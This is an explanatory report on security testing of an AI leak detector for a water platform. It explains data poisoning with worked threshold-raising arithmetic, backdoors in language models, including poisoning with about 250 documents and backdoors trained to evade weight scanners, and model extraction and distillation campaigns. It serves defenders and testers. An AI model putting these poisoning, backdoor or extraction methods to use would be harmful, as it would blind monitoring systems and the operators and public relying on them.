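Some poisoning makes a model worse in general. OWASP calls this sabotage and considers it relatively easy to detect, because the model fails on ordinary inputs. If false readings made the water detector miss half of all leaks, evaluating its accuracy on past faults would show it.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer in one case and leaves its other answers unchanged. A builder who fills tankers from the same main every Sunday night could train the detector to treat a high flow in that main at that time as normal. The detector's overall accuracy would barely change, and a tester would notice the poisoning only by testing a high Sunday-night flow in that main.

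A backdoor also lets the attacker control when the model fails, by supplying the trigger. OWASP gives the example of a fraud detector that ignores any transaction of one particular amount. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe an intrusion detector that lets an attacker through whenever the traffic contains a hidden trigger. They ran or evaluated a research programme on such backdoors for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and warn that backdoors stay dormant during normal testing.

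### Where poisoned data gets in

| Route | How the poison gets in | What it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor history | Someone tampers with a pipe or gateway for weeks, or edits the archive with a stolen key | Changing what the detector treats as normal |
| Operators' feedback | Someone with a console account marks real alarms as false | Hiding one site or one type of fault |
| Public datasets | Someone changes a web page or picture that the dataset includes | Backdoors in vision and language models |
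| Downloaded base models | The supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, alters the model before delivery | Backdoors that arrive ready-made |

The water detector learns from sensor history, so the first route matters most for it. The feedback route exists only if the training job learns from what staff click, in which case a bribed staff member can poison the detector without any technical skill. The last two routes lead to the summariser, whose language model someone else trained on text the water platform's operator has never seen.

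### How a thief can raise the alarm threshold

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose the detector monitors only the night flow into one district and raises an alarm when the flow exceeds the mean of the training readings plus three standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their mean. If clean readings follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is 3.

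Suppose a thief arranges for 10% of the training readings to be 2.9, just below the alarm threshold, and the other 90% are clean.

- Mean: 0.1 × 2.9 = 0.29
- Mean of the squares: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.9² = 1.741
- Variance: 1.741 − 0.29² = 1.657
- Standard deviation: √1.657 = 1.287
- New threshold: 0.29 + 3 × 1.287 = 4.15

A flow of 4 would have raised an alarm before, but the new detector accepts it because its threshold is 4.15. The false readings raised no alarm either, since at 2.9 they were below the old threshold of 3. Staff would notice only that there were fewer alarms, because a clean reading exceeds 3 by chance about once in 740 times but exceeds 4.15 only about once in 60,000.

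The thief can then raise the false readings to 4.05, and once these fill the same share of the window, the threshold rises to 5.03. The limit depends on p, the share of readings the thief controls. If the false readings always sit just below the current threshold, the threshold approaches 3/√(1 − 10p).

| Share of false readings | Threshold with false readings at 2.9 | Limit if the thief keeps moving them up |
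|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.14 | 3.16 |
| 5% | 3.63 | 4.24 |
| 10% | 4.15 | None |

A thief who can falsify 1% of a district's readings gains almost nothing by being patient, but one who can falsify 10% can eventually hide any flow the pipe can carry. Testers should therefore find out what share one person could falsify.

### The test is shorter than the retraining cycle

The training window covers 90 days, so a thief who falsifies one reading in ten needs three months before 10% of the training data is false. The three monthly retrainings in that period would set the threshold at about 3.43, 3.81 and 4.15.

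A test of ten working days spans twelve calendar days and includes a monthly retraining only about two times in five. If a tester falsified one live reading in ten throughout, the false readings would make up 1.3% of the training window, and a retraining on the last day would raise the threshold to about 3.18. A hot week could easily change the threshold by as much. If the poisoning happened before the test, the tester would find a threshold of 4.15 and have no clean detector to compare it with.

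On a copy, the tester can run the training job without waiting, first on the archived 90 days of readings and then on the same data with a tenth of one district's readings changed to 2.9. Comparing the two thresholds shows how easily the detector can be misled, and replaying past leaks through both detectors shows which leaks the second one would miss. To look for poisoning that has already happened, the tester can train another detector on the same months of the previous year and ask the engineers to explain any large difference.

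### Testers rarely see the training data

A contract usually gives testers accounts on the platform, but not months of customers' records. Even in a white-box test, testers may receive the model file without the data used to train it. The water platform's draft scope lets testers open the archive to prove that they can, but not read through it.

Access to the readings would help detect crude attacks. A single reading of 2.9 looks normal, but fewer than two clean readings in 1,000 exceed that value, so if 10% of a district's readings were 2.9, a plot of them would show a conspicuous spike. A careful thief would avoid the spike by spreading the false readings out. Someone would also have to know which district to plot, because the window holds about 104 million readings if each of the 4,000 sensors reports every five minutes.

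For public datasets and downloaded models, the client often doesn't have the data either. DSIT's Code says the discovery of poisoning in public training data is "likely to occur after training (if at all)". It therefore requires developers to document where the data came from and how they obtained it. These records let a developer check whether a model was trained on a dataset later reported as poisoned, but they don't prevent poisoning.

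### Poisoning a live model would harm the client

A tester can usually prove a break-in harmlessly, but proving that a live platform can be poisoned requires teaching its detector something false. Every utility would then depend on that detector, and any false readings left in the archive would influence later detectors after the test. This is the best reason for excluding live poisoning from the scope, but it doesn't justify excluding a trial on a copy of the platform.

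### A backdoor shows only under its trigger

Suppose a backdoored water-leak detector ignores leaks only when three of its 20 features are each within a narrow range, which happens 1% of the time for each feature. If the features vary independently, all three will be in range about once in a million readings. Replaying one sensor's 90-day window of 25,920 readings therefore has a 2.6% chance of including the trigger. Replaying the data from all 4,000 sensors would include it about 100 times, but nearly always when there was no leak, so a detector without the backdoor wouldn't raise an alarm either.

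Even a very large number of ordinary tests wouldn't reveal some backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a dishonest company that trains a loan classifier for a bank. In their first construction, the backdoor responds only to inputs carrying a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. They prove that a tester who can only query the model has no efficient way to find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ.

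The second construction hides a backdoor even from a tester who has the complete model and its training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. No efficient program can then distinguish the resulting model from one trained honestly.

These proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve, which cryptographers generally believe but nobody has proved. The second construction also covers only two simple kinds of model, one of which is a network with a single hidden layer. Most importantly, the attacker in these proofs is the company that trains the model. Goldwasser and colleagues think that a backdoor planted by data poisoning would probably be detectable. Their result is therefore more worrying for a utility that buys a finished detector from a supplier it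 doesn't trust than for one whose only likely attacker is someone with a stolen gateway.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, is more hopeful about defending against attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise a trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. Such an attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. The argument applies best to the feedback route, since the water detector's sensor history has no labels. But the defender needs examples that set off the backdoor, and Kaneko accepts that having the model file doesn't provide them. An investigator may collect some after an attack, whereas a tester on an ordinary engagement starts with none.

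### How little poison is enough

Before 2023, many researchers assumed that an attacker could alter a training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do it and what it would cost. Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, and some addresses belong to expired domains that anyone can buy. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. Earlier work had shown that 0.01% could be enough for some attacks.

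The researchers also found a way to poison copies of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually reverse vandalism within minutes, but the official snapshot copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit a page just before it is copied. The researchers warned the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied. Six adopted checks that compare each downloaded file with a hash recorded earlier, so buying an old domain is no longer enough to poison those datasets if users run the check.

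*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* measured poison as a share of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for language models the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

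One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest, the poison made up 0.00016% of the training text. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference when the researchers fine-tuned an existing model. These results cast doubt on OWASP's suggestion of outnumbering the poisoned examples with clean ones, at least for language models.

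The backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach. They didn't test whether it survives the safety training that commercial models receive afterwards. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

The figure of 250 doesn't apply to a small detector that uses averages. In the district example, 250 false readings at 2.9 would make up about 1% of one sensor's window and raise the threshold to 3.13. With ten times as much clean data, the threshold would be 3.01, so adding clean data helps here. A more flexible detector may behave more like a language model. If it compares each reading with the most similar past ones, a few dozen copies of a strange pattern might be enough to make that pattern look normal, however much other data there is. Testers should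 ask which type of detector the platform uses before deciding how many false readings to try.

A water thief also has less freedom than Souly and colleagues, who could write anything in a poisoned document, because the thief's readings must be physically plausible.

### What testers can check

The four obstacles apply mainly to detecting data poisoning in a live model. Testers can still establish how easily someone could poison the data and how well the operator would recover.

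Testers can start with ordinary penetration-testing work, listing every account that can change past readings, feedback labels, training code or the date of a retraining. If forty accounts can edit the archive and only three need to, the operator can remove the unneeded access within a day. DSIT's Code requires developers to keep training in a separate environment with minimal permissions. OWASP adds that this separation makes it possible to check the data again as it enters that environment, after any tampering upstream.

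The tester next checks provenance records, which show where each piece of training data came from and when it arrived. The tester picks one gateway and asks the operator to name every detector trained on its readings. An operator who can't answer wouldn't know which detectors to withdraw after finding a tampered gateway. Hashes help to show that nobody has changed a reading since it arrived, but they can't detect a reading that a thief falsified before then.

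A rollback drill tests recovery. DSIT recommends that operators be able to restore a "known good state", but this can be difficult. Suppose the tester announces that a gateway has been sending false readings for four months. The last four detectors are then suspect, so an operator who keeps only three has no clean one to restore. Even a clean detector from the spring may raise many false alarms in August. The operator should restore it as a stopgap and retrain without the suspect gateway's data, which requires keeping raw readings for longer than 90 days. The drill should measure how long both steps take.

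The poisoning trial on the copy gives the most direct evidence. The tester assumes control of a realistic number of gateways, replaces 1%, 5% and then 10% of a district's readings, retrains the model each time and replays past leaks. The tester can then report the smallest share that hid a leak, and should also explain how the false values were chosen, because better-chosen values might hide a leak with fewer replaced readings.

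The operator could also use the copy to try defences, such as replacing the mean with the median (the middle reading) and the standard deviation with a similar measure based on medians. In the district example, false readings making up 10% of the data would then raise the threshold to 3.57 instead of 4.15, and making them more extreme wouldn't raise it further. OWASP suggests splitting the training data at random between several models and looking for one whose results differ from the others. This would probably fail against this thief because about 10% of each model's data would be false. Splitting the data by month would work better because a model trained on the months before the theft would produce different results from the others.

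Carlini and colleagues recommend a delay before new content enters a dataset, which would also suit the water platform. If the training job left out the most recent two weeks, engineers would have time to investigate odd readings before a detector was trained on them. The operator should also record the threshold after every retraining. The tester can then check whether anyone would question a rise from 3 to 3.43.

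### Backdoor scanners

Some newer tools look for a backdoor in the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that first prompts a language model to repeat fragments of its training data, because backdoored models tend to leak the examples that poisoned them. The scanner then searches these fragments for possible triggers. A likely trigger draws the model's attention regardless of the rest of the prompt, makes the output much less varied and often still works when part of it is missing.

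Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, with no false positives. Microsoft warns that the scanner needs the model file, works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and has been tried only on language models.

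A trigger that isn't a fixed phrase may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a check on a model whose backdoor responded to text showing an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated outputs was related to Harry Potter. The check tested the idea that backdoored models leak their poisoned training data, not the complete scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step can find almost nothing.

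Khilar's own method compares the suspect model's parameters with those of the trusted model it came from, without running the suspect model. It uses about five clean variants to learn which differences are normal. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked out "ledger" from 49,152 possible word fragments. It found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. But when Khilar trained backdoored models to avoid the scan, the scan found none of their triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. A clean scan is therefore decent evidence that a careless attacker hasn't planted a backdoor, but poor evidence if the attacker knows the method.

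Neither tool works on an anomaly detector. Reese and colleagues found that examining parameters works best on small models for which clean reference models exist. This is encouraging, because the operator could train reference models on old data. They also found that methods developed for one kind of AI often fail on another, so someone would first have to build and test a version for the water detector.

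A scanner may also flag a weakness that nobody planted, because models sometimes learn false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut just like a planted trigger, so the operator has to deal with it too. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, so replacing the model is safer than repairing it.

The water platform's operator can't scan its summariser, because it rents the language model and never receives the model file. The operator can ask the supplier which scanner it uses, which version of the model it last scanned, and whether it scans again before each update.

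## Why does a test seldom measure model extraction?

Lack of time doesn't explain why penetration tests seldom include model extraction, at least for small models. Copying the water detector might take less than a minute, whereas poisoning it takes months. A competitor could want a copy to avoid the cost of developing its own detector, and a thief could want one to try out disguised readings in private. Either could make the copy with just a scoring key, without breaking in.

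### How 21 answers can give a model away

Suppose the detector uses logistic regression, one of the simplest ways to turn features into a score between 0 and 1. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a sum z, and returns the score 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Anyone who sees the exact score can calculate z as ln(score/(1 − score)). Each score therefore gives a linear equation in which only the weights and the constant are unknown.

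A model with two features has three unknowns, so three queries are enough.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score | z | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.119 | −2 | The constant is −2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.269 | −1 | The first weight is 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 1 | The second weight is 3 |

Extracting a model with d features takes d + 1 independent queries, meaning that none of the resulting equations follows from the others. The water detector has 20 features, so it would take 21 queries, or 21 seconds at 60 requests a minute. The queries needn't look unusual, because 21 independent sets of real readings would be enough. A utility using the interface normally could collect the answers in its first half-minute.

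*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports copying logistic models trained on public datasets this way, with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the amount of training data, so a model trained on ten years of readings takes no more queries to copy than one trained on a week's. The researchers also copied models they had set up in their own accounts on Amazon's prediction service. The largest took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds, and cost 15 cents.

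### Rounded scores, labels and larger networks

The operator can make copying harder by returning less detail. If scores are rounded to two decimals, each equation gives a range for z instead of an exact value, and the width of that range depends on the score. A score of 0.50 puts z within 0.02 of zero, while a score of 0.01 puts it anywhere from about −5.3 to −4.2. An attacker who can choose the inputs will therefore look for ones that score near the middle. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on logistic models with several classes. Rounding to four or five decimals gave no protection. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked much better than an attack without scores.

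An interface can also return only a label, such as "alarm" or "no alarm". The attacker then finds the model's decision boundary by adjusting the inputs until the label changes. For logistic models with two classes, the most thorough method took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as were needed with exact scores.

A neural network's equations have no direct solution, so the attacker trains a second network until its answers match the original's. With a decision tree, the confidence value often identifies the branch that an input has reached, so the attacker varies one feature at a time to find where the branches divide. The table's first row is the calculation for the water detector. The other rows come from the experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, with times converted to the water platform's rate limit.

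| Model | What it returns | Queries | Agreement with the original | Time at 60 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, 20 features | Exact scores | 21 | Complete | 21 seconds |
| Logistic, two classes | Labels | 827 on average | Over 99% | 14 minutes |
| Decision tree with 26 endpoints | Labels and confidence | 1,150 | 100% | 19 minutes |
| Neural network with 2,225 parameters | Scores | 11,125 | 99.96% | 3.1 hours |
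| Logistic, several classes | Labels | 26,000 on average | Over 99.9% | 7.2 hours |
| Small neural networks | Labels | 108,200 on average | 99.2% | 30 hours |

At one query per second, a tester with one key can send 288,000 queries in ten eight-hour days. All six attacks together would use about half of them. Even the half-day allotted to the scoring interface in the water platform's test plan allows 14,400 queries, enough for the first four attacks in the table combined.

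If the water detector were a neural network with 20 hidden units and a single output score, it would have 441 parameters. Extracting the network in the fourth row took five queries per parameter, with five scores in each answer. Since the detector would return only one score per answer, a cautious guess is 25 queries per parameter. That comes to about 11,000 queries, which would take about three hours.

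These are small models, and the estimate doesn't apply to every kind of detector. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that models combining many decision trees would be harder to copy, but they didn't test any. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues prove in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) that even some small networks are impractical to copy perfectly, because they behave differently only for a tiny share of inputs. If that behaviour depends on three features with 256 possible values each, it may affect one input in 16.8 million. Trying every combination at 60 a minute would take 194 days. Such networks are contrived, but a detector with a backdoor has the same property, and a copy made from ordinary queries would probably lack the backdoor.

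### How good does a copy have to be?

Copying a logistic model recovers its parameters. For many neural networks, an attacker can't recover the parameters from answers alone, because different parameters can produce identical behaviour. For example, Jagielski and colleagues note that multiplying everything that enters a hidden unit by a positive number and dividing everything that leaves it by the same number doesn't change the network's output. At best, the attacker can use the answers to build a functional copy, which behaves like the original for every input. In practice, most copies only come close.

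Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated set, for which the copy and the original give the same answer. Accuracy is the share for which the copy gives the right answer. A copy that catches leaks the original misses is more accurate but has lower fidelity. Such a copy would please a competitor but not a thief, who is looking for the original's mistakes.

Fidelity depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If the water detector raises an alarm for 1% of readings, a program that never raises an alarm has a fidelity of 99% but is useless. The tester should report fidelity separately for past leaks and for readings close to the alarm threshold, where a thief would operate.

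Nobody has established how often a copy must agree with the original for an extraction to count as successful. Tramèr and colleagues cite work on deep networks in which inputs that fooled a copy with about 80% agreement were very likely to fool the original too. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the attacker had all the training data and the training settings but reached no more than 93.4% agreement. A contract that set the bar at 95% could therefore pass a detector that a thief can copy well enough to find inputs that fool it. It would be better to define success by harm, for example by how often a disguised leak that gets past the copy also gets past the original.

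### Why contracts leave extraction out

Penetration testers look for access that an attacker shouldn't have, but model extraction uses the access a customer has already paid for. Every request carries a valid key and gets a normal response. A tester who collects 10,000 scores therefore has no finding to report unless the scope includes an extraction trial.

Limited budgets and expertise also discourage extraction trials. The invented testing firm estimated three days for a trial at the water platform, although the queries might take only a few hours. The remaining time would be spent choosing inputs, training copies and measuring them. If the tester doesn't know the model's type, Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying the attack for each likely type and seeing which copy best predicts answers that the tester has held back. The same set of queries can be used for every attempt, but the tester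 has to know how to train the models. A network specialist is more likely to confirm only that the rate limit works.

DSIT's Code encourages this emphasis on rate limits. Under provision 6.2, developers who offer outsiders an API (an interface for other software, like the scoring interface) "shall apply controls that mitigate attacks on the AI system via the API". The example given is limiting the access rate to make reverse engineering harder. Provision 9.4 only recommends ("should") that developers check that outputs don't let users "reverse engineer non-public aspects of the model or the training data". The water platform's operator can point to its limit of 60 requests a minute as a control under 6.2, even though the limit would delay an attacker copying a logistic detector by only 21 seconds. Only the check recommended in 9.4 would reveal how short that delay is.

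### Proofpoint's exposed spam scores

The best-known case of model extraction from a monitoring product involves an e-mail filter from the security company Proofpoint. In *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, Pearce and Landers (2019) published code that collected the filter's scores and used them to train a "copy-cat" model.

The researchers did not need a scoring interface because Proofpoint's software wrote its spam scores into message headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide. A stranger could collect these scores by sending messages to addresses that didn't exist, since a customer's mail server could return each message with the scores still attached.

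According to NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the copy could help an attacker write e-mails that receive better scores. The AI vulnerability database AVID (2023) reports that the live system did not detect the researchers' malicious e-mails.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes the flaw's importance, rating it 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The company says the copied score was an interim value that the product didn't use directly to block spam, and the copied engine played no part in detecting malware. It also says it updated its spam rules every five minutes, and most customers also used a newer engine that adapts to each recipient. Proofpoint has an interest in playing the flaw down, but these are good reasons to doubt that a copy of one engine would get an e-mail past the whole product.

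In the response, Proofpoint lists changes for customers to make and doesn't mention a software patch. It recommends rejecting mail for unknown recipients before it reaches the customer's server, so that no message comes back with scores. Customers can also stop adding the scores to headers, which the company says doesn't make the filter less effective. That is a good argument for leaving them out unless a customer asks for them.

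A tester who checked only the official interfaces would have missed this leak. On the water platform, scores might also appear in alert e-mails, exported reports and maintenance tickets.

### Language models, and copying through many accounts

Until 2024, researchers had copied only much smaller models in detail. That year, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the complete final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*).

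A language model's final layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every word fragment it might produce next. If there are 2,048 internal numbers, the scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways, even if the model has 100,000 fragments. After slightly more than 2,048 answers, every new list of scores is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals how many internal numbers there are. The answers also reveal the layer's parameters, apart from differences that don't affect the output. The interfaces returned only the top few scores, but customers could raise or lower the scores of chosen fragments, and the researchers used this to work out the rest.

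OpenAI had approved the extraction, and the researchers deleted the results. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. The method recovered only a small part of each model, and the models are now old. The case is still a good reason to test interface features in combination, because the attack used two features that each looked harmless alone.

In 2026, the concern was distillation, or training one model on another's answers. Companies do this legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Someone who distills a competitor's model cares more about the new model's accuracy than its fidelity to the original.

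Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently aimed to reproduce the Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the campaign in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) points out that Google's account is in effect a self-assessment, and finds its talk of intellectual property theft somewhat loaded.

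Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical data about the requests, but it didn't publish that data, and it used the same post to argue for export controls. Lichtenberg (2026) places the accusation within a long-running debate over where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins.

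If Anthropic's figures are right, each account averaged about 670 exchanges, which one water platform key could send in 11 minutes, so limits on individual accounts would hardly have slowed the campaign. Anthropic also says that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A ten-day test with one key can't imitate that. The test's 288,000 queries are less than 2% of the campaign's total, although they exceed the 150,000 or so that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek.

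A patient attacker could be just as inconspicuous at the water platform. The most demanding attack in the table above took 108,200 queries. Spread over 30 days, so that they all reach the same monthly detector, that is about 2.5 queries a minute, or one every four minutes from each of ten keys. But the platform has only a few customers, all with signed contracts, so creating ten fake utilities would be much harder than creating ten chatbot accounts. A stolen key or a dishonest contractor at a real utility is the more likely threat.

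### What answers reveal about people

A model's answers can also leak its training data. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a monitor only on patients from its heart unit, a successful attack reveals that the person was treated there. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs what the model has learned about a person or group, such as a recognisable face.

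Tramèr and colleagues show that copying a model first reduces the number of queries needed for inversion. An earlier attack on a model that recognised 40 people needed about 20,600 queries for each face, or more than 800,000 for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with only 41,216 queries and could then reconstruct all 40 faces on their own computer. The earlier attack would recover 13 faces within the 288,000 queries of a ten-day test. The model was simple and had a separate class for each person, so these figures may be a poor guide to current face recognition.

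Some models reveal even more because they score each input by comparing it with stored training examples. Tramèr and colleagues copied one such model, trained on handwritten digits, and recovered recognisable versions of the stored digits. An anomaly detector that compares each patient's readings with past patients' could have the same weakness. The risk is small for a detector that compares pressures in water pipes.

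DSIT's Code lists membership inference and model inversion among the attacks that threat models should cover. Owners of platforms that monitor people should include both in the scope of the test, and a tester can try them on a copy of the model trained on data about invented or consenting people.

### What a tester can measure

Score precision is the quickest thing to check. The tester lists every place where a score leaves the platform and how many decimals it has, and the operator asks which customers need that precision. Two decimals are probably enough for a utility whose alarm rule uses a threshold of 0.9. The tester should also leave out some features and see whether the interface still returns a score. For the largest decision tree that Tramèr and colleagues copied, using such incomplete queries reduced the number of queries needed from 101,057 to 29,609.

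Testing rate limits takes a little longer. The tester checks that the 61st request in a minute fails, then asks for a second key to see whether it doubles the allowance. A daily limit is also worth adding. If an honest customer needs 2,000 scores a day, a limit of 5,000 would not affect them, but it would stretch the time needed for the 108,200 queries from 30 hours to 22 days. No usable limit can protect a model that can be extracted from 21 answers.

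To test detection, the tester can send the same set of queries three times: quickly from one key, slowly from one key, and split between two keys belonging to different invented utilities. The staff who watch the interface shouldn't know when this will happen. They might notice features that change one at a time, or inputs that cluster around the alarm threshold. Anthropic found coordinated accounts partly through shared payment methods and synchronised timing, which the operator can look for only if it compares customers. If the tester uses ordinary readings, the staff may see nothing unusual, and the report should state which kind of query went unnoticed.

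The most informative test measures how closely copies of the detector match the original. The operator loads the current detector into the test instance and removes that instance's rate limit, so 108,200 queries at a tenth of a second each take three hours instead of 30. The tester builds copies from 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 answers, and reports the fidelity of each on ordinary readings, past leaks and readings near the threshold. The operator can then work out how long each number of queries would take under the live limits. Repeating the trial with rounded scores shows how much protection rounding adds.

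If a few thousand answers are enough to make a good copy of the detector, the operator should assume that a thief already has it. An intruder who can read the registry would have it anyway. In later years, the operator can skip the extraction trial and use the three days for evasion tests in which the tester works directly from the model file. A hospital should instead repeat the trial whenever it changes the model or what the interface returns, because assuming that the model has leaked doesn't protect the patients in the training data.
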